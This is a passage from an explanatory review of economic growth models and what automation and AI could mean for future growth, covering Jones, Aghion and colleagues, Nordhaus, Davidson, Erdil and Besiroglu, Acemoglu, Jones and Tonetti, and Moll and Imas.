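If growth had stayed at 1 percent, income after a century would be 2.7 times today's. Every row, even the first, shows most of the shortfall from that figure. So for the next few generations, the end of rapid growth in the number of researchers matters more than whether population holds steady or falls. The difference between a steady and a falling population becomes fundamental only later, because income rises ever more slowly but without limit if population is constant, and approaches a ceiling if it shrinks.

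Jones also reports that income takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its ceiling in the semi-endogenous model and about 250 years in Romer's. Those times match a population that falls by half a percent a year. If population fell by 1 percent a year, the rate behind his 60 to 90 percent figure, the same equations give 49 to 73 years in the semi-endogenous model and 97 in Romer's, so stagnation would arrive sooner than the published times suggest.

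Birth rates might recover before then. Some groups have much larger families than average and could become a growing share of the population. Ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, for example, have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. People may also keep moving to cities, where they may be more inventive, and this would delay the decline in new ideas. Machines and buildings would help less. They wear out by 3 to 5 percent a year or more, while populations are unlikely to shrink by much more than 1 percent a year, so a falling population is unlikely by itself to leave more of them per person.

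Dean Spears and Michael Geruso are less hopeful that birth rates will recover. In *After the Spike* (2025), they argue that nothing in the record suggests low rates will return to replacement on their own, and that a smaller population would make fewer discoveries. In a version of Jones's model where families choose how many children to have, a society that delays the best population policy too long can become stuck in permanent decline, even if it adopts that policy later.

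### The physical limit

Exponential growth must end eventually, even if ideas stay easy to find. At 2 percent a year, output after 8,200 years would be more than 10^70 times what it is today. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so every atom in it would have to support an economy larger than today's world economy. Because output measures value, it can grow without using more material, as when a better medicine replaces a worse one, but it is hard to see how improvements in quality could raise output that much.

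An economy growing at 30 percent a year would reach the same multiple sooner, in about 620 years. Both dates are too distant to matter much for decisions about AI this century. The slowdown that Jones describes is much nearer. If research stopped expanding faster than population today, growth could fall to about half a percent a year by the 2070s, though new researchers in China, India and elsewhere could delay that by decades. Near-zero growth would probably also require a shrinking population, which on the UN's projections puts it in the next century. If Fort and colleagues are right that firms find ideas as readily as before, even the slowdown may be avoidable.

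## Models in which machines replace workers: steady, stalled or explosive growth (1998 to 2023)

Jones describes a slowdown caused by a limited supply of researchers. The supply of machines isn't limited in the same way, so if they could do researchers' work, or everyone's, growth might continue without more people and might even speed up.

### Zeira's task model

Economists usually study this possibility by dividing work into tasks, as Joseph Zeira did in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998). Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, present a simple version. Output requires many tasks. People perform each one until someone automates it, and from then on capital performs it. Output is the product of all the tasks, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. If the automated tasks have a combined importance of *a*, this reduces to

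Y = A × K^a × L^(1 − a)

This is the Cobb-Douglas function from Solow's model, except that the exponent *a* now measures the share of the work that machines do. Output per worker still grows at *g*/(1 − *a*) in the long run. If technology improves by 1.33 percent a year and machines do a third of the work, output per worker grows 2 percent a year. If they do half, it grows 2.7 percent, and if they do two thirds, 4 percent. Each wave of automation raises the long-run growth rate because people can accumulate machines but not workers.

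History doesn't fit this prediction. In the model, owners of capital receive the share *a* of income, so two centuries of automation should have raised both that share and the growth rate. In the United States, both stayed fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. In 2016, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed one explanation: people invent new tasks about as fast as they automate old ones.

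### Steady automation and Baumol's cost disease

Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found another explanation by changing how tasks combine. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Zeira's model sets σ at one. When σ is below one, every task is essential, and the tasks that improve slowly limit total output.

Suppose machines do a share *m* of the tasks, with capital spread evenly over those and workers spread evenly over the rest. When σ is one half, output is

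Y = A / (m²/K + (1 − m)²/L)

As the number of machines grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, and output approaches A × L/(1 − m)². If machines do half the tasks, output can never exceed four times what the workers would produce without machines.

Now suppose people automate 1 percent of the remaining tasks every year. The share left to workers, 1 − m, falls by 1 percent a year, so its square falls by about 2 percent and output rises by about 2 percent. Workers move into fewer tasks, so they do more of each one, and fewer tasks limit output. Growth stays at 2 percent as the economy approaches full automation but never reaches it.

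In a simulation of such an economy by Aghion and colleagues, capital's share of income starts at zero and levels off at around one third, so workers still earn about two thirds of all income when machines do almost everything. This happens because of Baumol's cost disease, named after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. When an industry's productivity rises quickly, its prices fall, but people do not buy enough extra to make up for the lower prices, so spending shifts towards industries that improve slowly. Farming, for example, became far more productive, and its share of the economy shrank. Jones (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of slides for a talk at the International Monetary Fund, that labour's share can remain high even if capital does 99 percent of tasks.

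This model can reconcile a century of automation with steady growth only under special conditions. Automation must be the only kind of technical progress, and it must not outpace investment. If people also improve the machines they already have, as when the tractor replaced the plough, growth or capital's share will usually rise. Aghion and colleagues get closer to recent American experience by alternating 30-year periods of automation with 30-year pauses, which can produce slow growth alongside a high capital share, though they call the resemblance superficial.

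In the steady version, the pace of automation determines the growth rate. Automating half a percent of the remaining tasks each year would cut growth from 2 percent to 1 percent, and stopping automation would cause growth to fade to zero. Slowing AI would lower growth in the same way if all automation depended on it.

### Automating research

Research also consists of tasks, such as running experiments and analysing data. Aghion and colleagues apply the same model to them. With σ below one and φ below one, a single wave of research automation has only a level effect, because the tasks left to researchers still limit discovery. But if automation continues at a steady pace, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Their effective number keeps growing, and so do ideas:

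long-run growth of A = (growth in effective research per person + growth in researchers) / (1 − φ)

If σ is one half, automating 3 percent of the remaining research tasks each year raises effective research per person by 6 percent a year. If φ is −2, that sustains growth of 2 percent a year with no increase in the number of researchers. As long as automation continued, it could replace the population growth that semi-endogenous growth otherwise depends on.

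### What full automation changes

If machines do every task, *m* equals one, and the term for labour disappears from the production function. What remains is

Y = A × K

Diminishing returns in Solow's model arose because more and more machines shared the same workers. Now twice as many machines simply produce twice as much. If people save a share *s* of output and machines wear out at a rate δ, output grows at

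g + s × A − δ

Because A keeps rising, growth accelerates without limit. How soon it becomes dramatic depends on the starting point. In one example, people save 20 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, three units of capital produce one unit of output a year, and technology improves by 2 percent a year. Output then grows at 3.7 percent at first, 10 percent after 35 years and 30 percent after about 80. With more productive machines, growth would reach these rates sooner.

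Fully automating research can have a more extreme result, in which technology becomes infinite in finite time. Ideas then arrive at the rate K × A^φ, which is roughly proportional to A^(1 + φ) because capital grows along with technology. If φ is above zero, technology reaches infinity after 1/(φ × the initial growth rate) years, or 100 years if φ is one half and initial growth is 2 percent. If φ is below zero, growth slows. At the value of −2 that fits American data, automating research alone would not cause an explosion. Trammell and Korinek calculate that growth would rise temporarily as investment poured into research, and that long-run growth would increase from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

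Automating both production and research has a stronger effect than automating only one, since each speeds up the other. When σ is one, output can become infinite in finite time even if people still do some of the work. If machines do the same share *x* of tasks in both, this happens when *x*/(1 − *x*) exceeds 1 − φ. If φ is −2, machines would have to do more than three quarters of the tasks. When σ is below one, partial automation cannot produce this result.

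An economy cannot become infinite, so the equations must break down before that date. Aghion and colleagues describe two limits that would remain even if AI could do everything people do. Good ideas may be scarce, and AI would not increase the number available to find. Some essential processes may also resist improvement. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Power stations have improved only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much better they can get.

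### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that growth had begun to accelerate. He defined a singularity as yearly growth above 20 percent. In his model, a fixed number of workers use "information capital", such as computers and software, whose productivity rises by 10 percent a year. He set σ between workers and information capital at 1.25, so machines could replace workers fairly easily. Growth rose gradually at first and became extremely high after about 70 years. Wages also soared, although workers' share of income kept falling.

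He then checked American data, most of them ending between 2012 and 2015, for six signs of such a path.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour above one | Close to one, with too much uncertainty to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rising | It peaked in the 1950s | Failed |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed |
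| Capital growing ever faster than output | The ratio had drifted down since 1960 | Failed |
| Information capital becoming a larger share of all capital | Rising, although the share of computers had recently fallen | Passed |
| Hidden gains from computing visible in other industries | No broad acceleration | Failed |

Three tests failed, one was ambiguous and two passed. Even the two passes put a singularity about a century or more away. At its recent pace, capital's share would reach 80 percent, the level at which growth took off in the simulation, only around 2100. (The count depends on the version. The news site Futurism reported that two of seven signs were present in an earlier draft.)

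Nordhaus also examined 89 categories of consumer spending going back to 1929. Products whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, as Baumol's cost disease predicts. This shift slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

These results are good evidence that no acceleration had begun by the mid-2010s, but much weaker evidence about when one might begin, because Nordhaus got his dates by extending slow trends that better AI could change. Trammell and Korinek point out that an acceleration starting in automated research would give little warning in ordinary economic statistics. They also report that one of them has updated the tests to 2025 without changing the conclusions. A lasting rise in productivity growth would be more convincing evidence of an acceleration than a rise in information capital's share, or perhaps in the ratio of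 capital to output, because a boom in data-centre construction could quickly raise these before anyone became more productive.

### The case for explosive growth

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), started from a much longer record. Annual growth in world output first exceeded 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Davidson explains this acceleration by a loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began having fewer children. AI systems that could substitute for workers would restore it, because a richer economy could build more of them.

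The ancient figures are uncertain, and a curve fitted to them implies infinite output by 2047, so they can't be used to predict a date. They are mainly useful for showing that growth rates have changed greatly before. In a blog post about the research, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would drive explosive growth this century, meaning world output growing by about 30 percent a year. He gave at least a 25 percent chance to the opposite outcome, a world economy that by 2100 took about 50 years to double.

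Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give three arguments that AI could cause explosive growth. The first concerns growth through new ideas. In today's economy, investment can expand capital but not labour, and capital has an exponent of only about one third in the production function. AI workers would let investment expand both. The combined exponent of capital and labour would be one if no other input were scarce, and growth accelerates if it is above 0.68, assuming research becomes harder at the rate that Bloom and colleagues estimated.

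Their second argument assumes no technical progress. People invest in ordinary capital and in AI workers, and each AI worker produces as much as a person. Growth then exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output saved. Erdil and Besiroglu used one estimate of the human brain's computation, 10^15 operations a second, which would cost about $15,000 on the hardware of the time. At that cost, a saving rate of 20 percent is enough. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost is $150,000 and people would have to save everything they earned, although cheaper hardware could reduce the saving required. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

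In the third argument, some tasks require people. If machines supply unlimited amounts of every other task and workers move to the remaining share *f* of tasks, output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ)).

| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 times | 4 times | 10 times |
| 25% | 8 times | 16 times | about 100 times |
| 10% | 32 times | 100 times | about 2,200 times |
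| 5% | 89 times | 400 times | about 22,000 times |

These are level effects, but large ones could produce explosive growth while they lasted. A hundredfold rise averages 30 percent a year if it takes just under 18 years, and under 10 percent if it takes 50. The table also shows that the results depend heavily on σ. Erdil and Besiroglu took their range for it from studies of capital and labour as a whole, which may be a poor guide to how easily one task replaces another. Unlimited machine work is also a generous assumption, since they estimated that all the computers in the world at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

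Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI comes to do nearly all human work. Trammell and Korinek give no probabilities, but find that fully automating production would greatly speed up growth in almost any standard model. The effect of automating research alone is much less certain.

### Bottlenecks and the replies to them

*The Great Inflection?* is a 2023 magazine debate between Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu about whether AI that could do most or all human tasks would lead to explosive growth. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the usual rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu gave it a 65 percent chance, and Clancy gave it 10 to 20 percent.

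Clancy's main evidence was that machines had been taking over dock work, assembly and calculation for a century without speeding up growth. He imagined an economy that automates 1 percent of research tasks each year and moves the freed workers to the remaining ones. If each task also takes 1 percent more hours every year because research is getting harder, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2 percent. Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth would most likely require automation to speed up or become complete. He thought AI would do this, since one system could take over many tasks at once and investment could rapidly expand the computing power behind it. Clancy noted that a huge increase in computing for AI had not yet had that effect.

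**Slow adoption.** Clancy expected many small obstacles to delay AI, such as jobs that are not described in writing and that a robot might have to learn as slowly as an apprentice. Jones observes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu thought 30 to 40 years was the longest plausible gap between AI's first noticeable effects and full automation. They also argued that growth would surge near the end of that period, when automating the last tasks removed the last bottlenecks. Even a slow transition could matter a great deal. A ten-thousandfold rise in output over 80 years would not count as explosive, but it would mean average growth of 12 percent a year.

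**Regulation.** Doctors, lawyers and plumbers need licences, new drugs need trials, and governments might restrict AI itself. Besiroglu replied that the cost of training a given AI system was falling by about 60 percent a year. At that rate, a system that costs $100 million to train would cost about $10,000 ten years later, and enforcing a ban would take extraordinary surveillance. But this applies only to copying existing systems, and the most capable ones may still need large data centres, which Erdil and Besiroglu accept are easier to regulate. They also cite Britain's failure to keep its industrial machinery secret between the 1780s and 1840s, but stopping technology from spreading abroad is a different problem from limiting its use at home. Besiroglu expected the potential profits to overcome many restrictions. Clancy objected that this assumes AI will be as powerful as Besiroglu believed,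 which was the point in dispute.

Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income. If that share stayed at 5 percent and machines did all the work, long-run growth would be *g*/0.05, where *g* is the rate of technical progress. The 1.33 percent technical progress that now gives 2 percent growth would then give nearly 27 percent. Resources might become a tighter constraint as the economy expanded, but probably not immediately. Human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface. By Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, built-up land could expand nearly a hundredfold. Even if output could grow only in proportion to built-up land, it could grow at 30 percent a year for over 15 years.

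Time may be harder to replace. Crops need a season to grow, and researchers must wait to see whether a patient recovers. Besiroglu suggested running many experiments at once and replacing others with simulations. Clancy considered this speculative. The approach would probably work better for testing rockets, which a company can launch in batches, than for studying the long-term effects of a drug.

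Some tasks may stay with humans because customers prefer it. Audiences still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better, and Korinek has suggested that people may also go on preferring human childcare, sport and religious services. Erdil and Besiroglu guessed that such preferences cover 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks and put σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.7, which would still allow output to rise more than a thousandfold. If the preferences covered a quarter of tasks and σ were one third, output could rise at most eightfold. Reaching that limit in ten years would mean growth of 23 percent a year, and reaching it in 30 would mean about 7 percent. People might also keep control of important decisions because they do not trust AI, which would have the same effect as if those decisions could not be automated.

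Clancy thought that no single obstacle would prevent explosive growth but that together they probably would. Erdil and Besiroglu warned against treating the obstacles as independent, since AI capable enough to overcome one might overcome the others too. Neither side had direct measurements of the share of tasks that would stay with people, or of how much those tasks would hold back the rest. Both also used models far outside the conditions economists built them for, which is why Clancy distrusted any precise forecast.

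Trammell and Korinek add that full automation would not require sudden progress in AI. If machines can do all human work at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth building. But if growth fades first, wages could level off before such machines become profitable.

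## Estimates in which unautomated tasks hold growth back (2024 to 2026)

Since 2024 several economists have tried to make the measurements that Clancy and Besiroglu lacked, and most expect modest growth over the next decade or two. The lowest well-known estimate is Daron Acemoglu's, which he circulated in 2024 and published in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025).

Acemoglu used a shortcut called Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 5 percent of the economy's costs and AI makes it 20 percent cheaper, the economy can make the same goods for 1 percent less, so TFP rises by about 1 percent. The total gain from AI is the share of work it affects multiplied by the average saving on that work. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula, replaced three of its four inputs and got an estimate almost ten times as large.

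| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of that work where using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs in that work | 57% | 57% |
| Rise in TFP over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Added TFP growth per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The first row makes the most difference. Acemoglu's figure comes from a 2023 study of which tasks a large language model could speed up, while Aghion and Bunel preferred a study that rated jobs by the abilities they require. The 23 percent comes from research on computer vision and measures how often AI was worth buying at the prices of the time. Using it for a whole decade assumes that AI gets no cheaper. If computing costs keep falling by 22 percent a year, the share reaches about 50 percent within ten years, and if they halve every year, it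 reaches about 80 percent. Acemoglu estimated the saving by averaging the results of experiments with customer-service staff and analysts. Aghion and Bunel added an experiment in which programmers gained 56 percent, which Acemoglu had left out because it tested too narrow a task. Their lowest and highest values for each input give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

The three inputs that describe the technology are now out of date. The experiments tested people working with AI assistants from 2023 or earlier. In May 2026, Jones told an audience that a model from the AI company Anthropic had done better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam. A saving of 27 percent looks too low for work that such a system can do alone, and the estimate that AI can affect 19.9 percent of work also looks too low. Acemoglu's result is now better read as an estimate of what the AI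 of 2023 could have added.

Neither calculation shows how quickly firms will reorganise. Early electric factories kept the layout of water mills, with every machine along one turning shaft, and gained little until each machine had its own motor. Aghion and Bunel put that delay at about thirty years. As a cross-check, they assumed that AI would raise productivity growth as much as earlier technologies did. Electricity added 1.3 points a year in Europe in the 1920s, and computers added 0.8 points in the United States after 1995. In either case they expect a level effect, because growth falls back once firms have finished adopting AI. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London reaches a similar figure by counting investment in software, data and other intangible assets. His central estimate, in the summary of a talk on the MS2Discovery website, is as much as 1 point a year for the United States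 and about 0.3 for Europe.

All these figures concern the production of goods and services. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu dismisses AI's effect on research in a single sentence, although making research more capital-intensive could by itself double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel also leave out research and say their estimate may therefore be too low.

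### A production function with weak links

Hulten's theorem works well for small improvements. After large ones, the tasks that became cheap account for less of the economy's spending, so further progress on them adds less. How much less depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, built a model around this effect. The production function that Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use is

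Y = Z × (sum over all tasks of α_i × Y_i^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here Y_i is the amount of task *i* that the economy performs, α_i is the importance of that task, and Z covers anything else that affects productivity, such as better product quality. People or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, so the inner exponent is −7/3 and the outer exponent is −3/7.

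Suppose there are only two tasks, equally important, and one unit of each makes one unit of output. Doubling the amount of one task while holding the other fixed raises output by 25 percent. An infinite amount of it raises output by only 35 percent, because the other task has become the weak link.

Most of what follows depends on σ being this low. Studies usually find an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below one. One review estimates it at 0.3, and two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on σ, because firms can switch tasks from people to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

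They also point to computers, whose share of American business income fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, even though a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily stand in for other tasks, businesses should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. This is good evidence about the computers businesses have used so far, which mostly did narrow tasks, but weaker evidence about systems that can do whole jobs.

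### How much past growth came from automation

Handing a task from people to machines adds nothing at the moment of the switch, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machines go on improving faster than people do. TFP growth therefore splits into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

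The baseline is the growth rate of Z plus the rate at which people get better at the tasks they still do. That second rate is probably small. Jones and Tonetti doubt, for example, that a graduate today is much better at inverting a matrix without a computer than a graduate was in 1950.

Separating the two parts requires knowing how fast businesses automated tasks, and no statistical office records that. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry, including only tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. They then had it estimate how far the industry had automated each task in each decade. They call this a heroic measurement. By their estimates, the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023, so the share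 left to people shrank by about 1.7 percent a year.

The method also assumes that firms tend to automate tasks with high labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines are often good at things people find hard, such as chess, and bad at things people find easy, such as walking and seeing.

On these figures, the baseline contributed at most −0.1 percentage points a year after 1950, and machines improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people. Capital received 35 percent of income on average, so the faster improvement in machines accounts for all of the 1.2 percent TFP growth.

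Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same pace but had taken over no more tasks after 1950. By 2023, capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42 percent, because ever better machines would have been doing the same limited set of tasks. TFP growth would have been about 1 percentage point a year lower, a loss of 87 percent before rounding. In the industries for which they calculated the effect of stopping automation in 1987 instead, the loss of TFP growth ranges from 20 percent in computer manufacturing to 57 percent in car making.

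Their hypothetical freeze covers every kind of automation, from farm machinery to spreadsheets, so the 87 percent is not an estimate of the effect of halting AI. They also assume that researchers would have carried on as before, but researchers would probably have put more effort into tasks that machines already did, or into tools that help people.

The next table gives Jones and Tonetti's checks for private business. The last column keeps σ at 0.3 and halves the rate of automation that ChatGPT reported.

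| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | Automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, points a year (at most) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Machines' lead over people, points a year (at least) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost in the freeze (at least) | 57% | 87% | 134% | no figure given |

A different σ changes the size of the result, but automation still accounts for most of the growth. Halving the automation rate largely removes the result, because the baseline could then explain 1.1 of the 1.2 points of growth, and the smallest loss consistent with the data would be close to zero. An error that large seems possible because the data are a language model's judgements of how automated each industry was in the 1950s. The estimate has also changed. In February, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, put automation's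 share of past growth at around half. The March draft, which gives the 87 percent figure, includes a warning that its numbers may change.

Some evidence that does not depend on ChatGPT also supports Jones and Tonetti's view that automation mattered a great deal, though it does not support any particular percentage. When economists fit a production function with σ below one and no explicit tasks, they find that the productivity of American capital fell by 1 percent a year. That decline would be strange if machines were simply getting better at a fixed set of jobs, but it makes sense if businesses kept spreading their capital over more tasks.

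### What unlimited AI would add

The same production function shows how much AI could add if it did part of the economy's work without limit. Divide the tasks into those AI takes over and all the others. Each group contributes one term to the sum inside the brackets, and each term's fraction of the sum equals the group's share of income. Because the exponent is negative, an infinite amount of a task brings its term down to zero. If the tasks AI takes over had a share *s* of income, the sum falls to 1 − *s* of what it was. Raising that to the outer power, σ/(σ − 1), gives

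new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| What AI does without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2 percent of GDP) | 0.9 percent more output | 2 percent more | 6 percent more |
| Cognitive work (one third of GDP) | 19 percent more | 50 percent more | 3.4 times as much |
| Everything except 5 percent of GDP | 3.6 times as much | 20 times | 8,000 times |

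The one-third figure is based on the assumption that half of all pay goes to work a person could do remotely on a computer. (Jones and Tonetti report the gain at σ = 0.3 as 18 percent, but the formula gives 19.) When Jones tells audiences that infinite software would make Americans just 2 percent richer, he is using the rule for σ = 0.5. At the value he and Tonetti prefer, the gain is less than half of that.

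These gains are small partly because the formula holds everything else constant, including what the displaced workers do. Suppose AI did all cognitive work, and the people who used to do it moved into the remaining human jobs and performed them as well as anyone already there. The output of those jobs would double, and at σ = 0.3 the total gain would be about 48 percent instead of 19. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula lets workers move like this, which is why it gives 400 times where the table gives 20. The software figure also omits any further tasks that better software would allow machines to take over.

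### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti's simulations include that feedback and assume that a constant share of output is spent on research. New ideas improve machines a great deal and people a little. As machines improve, firms use them for more tasks, in both research and production. Ideas become harder to find at the rate in Jones's earlier work, with λ at 1 and φ at −2.

In the first simulation, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in American business since 1950. Growth of income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been at constant growth.

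In the second simulation, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In an updated version Jones presented in May 2026, growth reaches 13 percent in 2040. The March simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are probably too early even if all machines do start improving that fast.

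Growth in the very long run depends on the tasks that are hardest to automate. If machines eventually do all of them, growth explodes. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, Baumol's cost disease eventually slows growth to half a percent a year, the rate at which the simulation assumes people improve. In the baseline case, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Based on historical patterns, the three paths look the same for about 75 years, so economists could not tell from this century's growth figures which path the economy was on.

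In the baseline case, whether growth explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ:

Φ = λ/(1 − φ) × (θ_L + θ_K × s/(1 − s))

θ_L and θ_K are the percentages by which 1 percent more ideas raises the productivity of people and of machines, and *s* is capital's long-run share of income, about 0.36. If output rises by 1 percent, so does research spending, and the stock of ideas eventually rises by λ/(1 − φ), or a third of a percent. The expression in brackets is the extra output that each percent of ideas brings, including output from the capital that a richer economy accumulates.

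Historical patterns imply that θ_L is 0.5 and θ_K is 4.13, so Φ is 0.95. One percent of extra output leads to a further 0.95 percent, then 0.90 percent, and so on. Because these rounds shrink, growth settles at nΦ/(1 − Φ), where *n* is population growth. When Φ is above one, each round is larger than the last, and growth accelerates without limit even if the population is constant. In the computer-industry simulation, Φ is 2.06.

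The historical value of Φ is so close to one that small changes in it greatly alter the long-run result. With population growing at 1 percent a year, growth would eventually reach 19 percent, but it would reach only 9 percent if Φ were 0.9. If capital's share settled at 38 percent rather than 36, Φ would exceed one and growth would explode. Capital's actual share in 2023 was 42 percent. These differences would not noticeably change growth over the next few decades, because an economy with Φ near one accelerates slowly.

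*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) lists several ways AI might clear bottlenecks faster than the model allows. New ideas in the model improve machines equally at every task, but real firms have strong reasons to aim research at the tasks that hold them back. Digital workers might multiply much faster than people. Machines might also help people with bottleneck tasks, whereas the model assigns each task entirely to one or the other. All these changes would speed growth up, but the simulations already assume continued population growth of 1 percent a year, which is more than rich countries can expect.

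Jones does not think the effects will stay small. In the journal version of his essay on AI, published in Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), he writes that growth might even exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates almost all the weak links. According to a note in that version, he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026. The company first approached him after he finished the essay.

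### Moll and Imas's five conditions

Moll and Imas describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI, and they accept that a textbook Solow model with AI workers can produce explosive growth. They still think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, and note that even Anthropic's economic model reaches double digits only in its extreme scenario. In their view, double-digit growth would require all of the following:

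- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, rather than shifting to things that still need people or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- Cyber incidents involving AI do not destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

The condition about spending rules out Baumol's cost disease, so it restates the argument over σ. The condition about buyers and investment concerns a problem that growth models usually leave out. In Solow's model, people always buy or invest everything the economy produces, but in reality a firm that expects few customers may not build a new factory.

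Double-digit growth probably does not need all five conditions. Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation with cheap AI workers gave growth above 30 percent with no technical progress, so automated research may not be essential. If each condition had a 70 percent chance of holding and they were independent, all five would hold only 17 percent of the time. But the conditions are related. AI that could automate the whole economy could presumably automate most research too, so the chance of all five holding is higher than 17 percent.

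Moll has bet money on his view, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 in total against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if American GDP per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with an earlier peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. If official statistics ever include AI systems in the population, the bettors will still count only humans.

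At these odds, betting against explosive growth makes money on average if the chance of such growth is below 20 percent, so Moll could take the bet without considering it extremely unlikely. He would also win if growth peaked at 12 percent, even though his and Imas's view would have proved wrong.

### Substitution or speed

Acemoglu disagrees with Aghion and Bunel about how much work AI will affect within a decade and how much it will save. σ hardly matters for gains of that size. Evidence about prices, capabilities and adoption could settle most of the dispute.

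In longer forecasts both σ and the speed of automation matter. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation that shows their effects side by side:

Φ ≈ (improvement of people + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

With people improving by 0.5 percent a year and output growing by 3 percent, it gives these values:

| | People's tasks shrink 1.7 percent a year (American business since 1950) | People's tasks shrink 4 percent a year (computer industry) |
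|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| σ = 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| σ = 0.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 |

Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.7 has the same effect on Φ as moving from the historical pace of automation to the computer industry's. Erdil and Besiroglu used 0.7 in some calculations, so the faster growth they estimate comes partly from the higher σ. But economists have decades of data on substitution, most of which points to values well below 0.7. They have much less reason to expect the historical pace of automation to continue, since AI could change it.

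That pace comes from machines built for one purpose. A combine harvester cannot drive a taxi, so each task needed its own invention, and the hardest tasks took longest to automate. As Besiroglu noted, one AI system might take over many tasks at once, especially if it can apply what it learned in one job to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this.

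They expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, including rewiring renovated buildings, teaching kindergarten and caring for confused patients at night. Someone who expects capable general-purpose robots by about 2030 can accept the whole model and still reject that timetable. Once machines can do nearly everything, σ between human and machine tasks matters little, because people no longer hold production back, though energy or materials might. The rest of the economy may also be able to grow without some of the work that stays human, such as professional sport.

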